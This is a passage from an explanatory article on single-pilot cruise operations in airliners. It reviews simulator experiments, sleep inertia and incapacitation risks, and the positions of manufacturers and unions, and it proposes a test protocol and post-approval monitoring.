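Much of the gap in the last row comes from one crew that took 11 minutes, and clearing the warning was not urgent. This is mildly reassuring about whether a crew can follow a well-practised procedure soon after one pilot wakes.

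The test provides much less evidence about a sudden emergency during deep sleep, because the airport closure had already woken the resting pilots, and those with sleep recordings had woken from light sleep. One of the three woken pilots also judged himself unfit to act. His captain put out the fire alone, but reported that doing both jobs took more effort.

### The A350 experiment: a closed airport and a missing cross-check

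Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch (2025), in *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, tested decisions more thoroughly. In the first scenario, a passenger's condition worsened, improved and worsened again until a doctor asked for an immediate landing. Meanwhile, strong crosswinds closed Lisbon, the obvious place to divert to. One pilot, flying alone, chose Lisbon anyway. He noticed the mistake only after his captain returned and they went through the decision together. The correction added just a few minutes to the flight, but discovering the closure on the approach would have been more serious.

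One wrong choice in nine flights is weak evidence that being alone causes such mistakes. In another crew, a captain who had returned to the cockpit also first chose Lisbon, after missing an official notice about the airport. Two-pilot crews might make this error about as often but catch it sooner. A broader result also suggests that a second pilot helps catch mistakes. Lone pilots began a diversion without waiting for the captain in eight of the 18 flights, and the crews changed the destination in four of those eight after the captain returned to duty. Some of these changes may reflect different preferences, but they show how often the second opinion affected the outcome.

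The lone pilots rated the hydraulic failures as more mentally demanding than the medical scenario, with medians of 7.9 and 3.0 out of 10. Individual ratings ranged from 0 to 10. One pilot accidentally switched off the autopilot just after the first failure and noticed only because this set off another alarm.

The researchers had also made a rule that the returning pilot must take no action for 15 minutes, to allow for the effects of sleep. The returning pilots broke it in 11 of the 18 flights, even though the experimenters had explained it carefully. They found it artificial to sit and watch, especially as captains responsible for the flight. An approval based on this rule would therefore rely on crews doing something they are unlikely to do. The returning pilots' early help also probably made the lone pilots' workload lower than it would have been under the rule.

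Deciding to wake a colleague is difficult. In the medical scenario, five of the nine lone pilots waited to wake their colleague until the doctor wanted an immediate landing. Those who did so earlier tended to have less work later. Almost all participants expected to feel pressure in real life not to wake someone without a good reason, and first officers said the pressure would be worse if the sleeper was the captain.

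### Thirty-five minutes and fifteen seconds

In *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) combined the experiments with surveys and earlier research. They concluded that, as of June 2025, nobody could show that one-pilot cruise was as safe as normal operations. Their main concerns were cross-checking, detecting an incapacitated pilot and *sleep inertia*, the grogginess and impaired thinking that follow waking.

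Sleep inertia can last up to 35 minutes. If an aircraft suddenly loses cabin pressure at 35,000 feet, people typically have 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness. In that time the sleeping pilot would have to wake, realise what was happening and put on an oxygen mask. The researchers could not establish whether 15 seconds is enough.

The two figures measure different abilities. A person can be too groggy to choose an airport but still able to put on a mask. Sleep inertia is also worst just after waking and then fades. Sauvet, Beauchamps and Cabon, who reviewed the research, say that applying the findings to pilots' performance is hypothetical. Rutten and colleagues also assumed that aircraft suited to one-pilot cruise would start an emergency descent automatically. Pilots who sleep on long flights today face the same danger, but two colleagues are normally awake at the controls. With one-pilot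 cruise, if the only pilot at the controls is slow to put on a mask, there may be nobody able to act.

The lone pilot could also fall ill. In an older simulation, a colleague took between 30 seconds and four minutes, and 90 seconds on average, to notice that a pilot had become subtly incapacitated. The researchers found no device that could detect all forms of impairment as well as a colleague. Cabin crew could check on the pilot every 15 minutes, but they might arrive too late, and cargo flights have no cabin crew.

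In US accident records from the 1980s, 32 cases of pilot incapacitation on charter and similar flights led to 32 deaths, all in single-pilot operations (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025, *Report on the Preliminary Safety Risk Identification for SiPOs*). In each of 51 cases on scheduled airline flights, the other pilot recovered the aircraft safely. One-pilot cruise falls between these situations, because a second pilot is on board but may need several minutes to take over.

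The lone pilot also can't leave the seat, even to use the toilet. The planned rest lasted two and a half hours, and healthy pilots go a little more than two hours between toilet visits on average.

The two experiments included a total of 14 crews, too few to prove that one-pilot cruise is as safe as having two pilots on duty. The case against approval is mainly that nobody has yet replaced some of the functions a second pilot performs. The manufacturers had not given the researchers details of their planned systems, so the study assessed today's cockpits and leaves open whether a better one could pass.

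### The case for it and the case against

Airbus, quoted by Travel Tomorrow, argues that new technology would let crews "better organise their presence in the cockpit during the cruise phase". Supporters also argue that little happens in cruise, airlines are short of pilots, and cockpits have already shrunk from five people in the 1950s to two, according to Forbes BiH's *Da li će putnički avioni sa jednim pilotom postati stvarnost*. The saving could be large on the longest flights. These need four pilots because they last longer than one crew's shift, according to Digi24's *Autoritatea de reglementare a UE dă înapoi în ce privește autorizarea zborurilor*.

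Supporters can also point out that one pilot is already effectively alone for part of many flights. A practice called controlled rest allows a tired pilot to nap in the cockpit seat for up to 45 minutes while the other flies. Hilditch (2020) found that pilots at one long-haul airline took these naps on 46% of 239 flights. A fair test would therefore compare one-pilot cruise with what crews do now, including the naps, rather than with an ideal crew of two alert pilots.

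Controlled rest is short and unscheduled, and airlines use it against unexpected tiredness, whereas one-pilot cruise would make a longer absence part of the flight plan. If regulators also lengthened the permitted duty hours, an interrupted rest could leave the crew too tired to reach the destination, which would add to the pressure not to wake the resting pilot. Rutten and colleagues expect no economic benefit without longer duty hours, so the financial case depends on the change that would make interruptions most disruptive.

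The pilots' unions object to losing a second person who can notice mistakes and take over. Fliegerweb's *VC lehnt Single Pilot Operations ab* gives the German union's case, made during an assembly of the UN's aviation body. The union argues that a lone pilot has far more work in a crisis and that no system can yet replace a pilot who falls ill. It also rejects moving the second pilot to the ground, because data links are too slow and too exposed to attack.

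The unions also have recent figures on fatigue. According to AVweb's *Survey Finds Widespread Fatigue Among European Airline Pilots* (2026), 76.8% of 7,200 European pilots said they had briefly fallen asleep while operating an aircraft in the previous four weeks. The European pilots' union published the survey, and tired pilots may have been more likely to answer it. Even if the true share is half as large, a second pilot who is awake must often be covering for one who is asleep. Supporters could reply that this shows how badly pilots need proper sleep in flight.

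Both sides have money at stake, since manufacturers want to sell the aircraft and unions want to protect jobs. That is a reason to check their evidence, but it doesn't show who is right. On present evidence, the unions have the better case, because a colleague can already cross-check a pilot's work and take over quickly, while the proposed replacements are still under development.

*EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (Goytia, 2025) reports that the agency's January 2025 plan postponed the decision from 2027. EASA now wants manufacturers to first prove new "smart cockpit" technology in normal two-pilot flights, including systems that reduce workload and monitor the pilots' alertness. Dubois, in *Single-Pilot Operations Run Out Of Steam In Europe*, says advanced automation projects such as Airbus's Dragonfly may stay at the research stage for some years. But *RCO Update*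 (2025), from the American pilots' union ALPA, warns that the pressure for smaller crews has not ended.

### A test protocol

The protocol below uses one-pilot cruise as its example, but the same steps would suit a control room or a drone station. Nobody has tried the full protocol.

1. *Write down the assumptions.* For each hazard, the designer states what the operator will notice, how soon, and what they will do. The list includes every alert that the underlying fault produces.
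2. *Look for common problems.* About ten crews fly a range of events, and the designer fixes what goes wrong. Successes at this stage don't count towards approval.
3. *Confirm the final design.* Fresh crews meet one critical event without warning, in a session that begins with a long quiet period at a tiring time of day. The resting pilot really sleeps. Any later events in the session provide extra information but do not count as first surprises.
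4. *Compare.* Other crews meet the same event under today's rules, including controlled rest.

| Event | What to measure | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Cabin pressure alarm during deep sleep, without any real loss of pressure | Seconds until each pilot has a mask on | Either pilot takes more than 15 seconds |
| False airspeed, with every alert it would cause | Flight path, and time to a safe nose angle and thrust | The aircraft leaves its safe limits |
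| The lone pilot, secretly briefed, slowly stops responding | Time until the system notices and wakes the colleague | The system misses it, or takes longer than a colleague would |
| The best diversion airport closes through a routine message | Whether the crew finds out before committing to it | The crew starts an approach there |
| Nothing at all | Missed radio calls, brief sleeps and unnecessary wake-ups | More missed calls than crews have under today's rules |

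The tester has to define failure before the first crew flies. In the A350 experiment, three crews calculated their landing distance without reverse thrust. By that calculation, only London, about an hour further away, had a long enough runway. The researchers could not tell whether the crews had forgotten reverse thrust or were being cautious. Without a rule set in advance, supporters of the arrangement could count this choice as prudent while opponents counted it as an error.

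For each critical event, the system passes if none of 59 crews fails, or if at most one of 93 fails and the tester chose that plan. Under the 59-crew plan, one failure ends the trial. If the designer then changes the system, the count restarts at zero, because the earlier crews tested a different design. The results should include the slowest response as well as the average, because one sleeping pilot who takes a minute to find a mask matters more than ten who take eight seconds.

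Finding enough crews would be the main obstacle. At the A320 experiment's rate of five crews in ten months, finding 59 would take almost ten years. The A350 experiment recruited nine pilots and paid each €500. A manufacturer could pay much more, or arrange with airlines to use crews already coming for training. If there were still too few crews to test every event with the full number, the tester should reserve the full number for the events that leave the least time to recover.

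### Keeping count after approval

Passing the simulator trial should lead only to limited use, since even 59 perfect crews would not rule out a large risk. At first, both pilots could stay awake in the cockpit while one works as if alone. The other would step in when necessary, and the airline would record each intervention and the reason for it. If 30,000 such periods passed without a necessary intervention, the true rate of necessary interventions would probably be below one in 10,000 periods. This would also provide the two-pilot experience that EASA wants.

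Accidents are too rare to show quickly whether an arrangement is working, but crews often correct problems. A US working group of industry and government experts reported in 2013 that crews managed an aircraft malfunction on about a fifth of the normal flights that observers watched from the cockpit. If that share held today, crews would manage malfunctions on more than 7 million flights a year, compared with 51 accidents in 2025. Most of those malfunctions would probably not cause an accident even if the crew did nothing. But accident statistics leave out nearly all of this work, so they can't show what a second pilot contributes.

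Lion Air had such a warning on 28 October 2018, the day before its crash, when another crew met the same fault in the same aircraft. With help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, they cut the power to the tail's motor and completed the flight. According to the Indonesian investigators, the captain's maintenance report mentioned the disagreeing speeds and altitudes, but not the stall warning or the procedure the crew had used. A new crew took off in the aircraft the next morning without that information.

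An airline should therefore record successful interventions as carefully as failures. Useful entries include unplanned autopilot disconnections, mode corrections, rejected recommendations from the automation, and anything one pilot caught that the other had missed. Flight data can supply the first two automatically, but the others need short reports from pilots, who will write them honestly only if the airline doesn't use them for discipline. AVweb reports that only 11.9% of the pilots in the fatigue survey trusted their airline's system for reporting fatigue, so many airlines would have to earn that trust first.

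The number of interventions means little by itself. Suppose flight data show 200 wrong autopilot modes in the first year, and crews correct 180 of them in time. In the second year there are 100 wrong modes, and crews correct 80. Interventions have fallen by more than half and the automation is causing fewer problems, but crews now catch 80% of the wrong modes instead of 90%, and they still miss 20. Crews have become less attentive, and the airline should find out why before it extends the time that a pilot spends alone.
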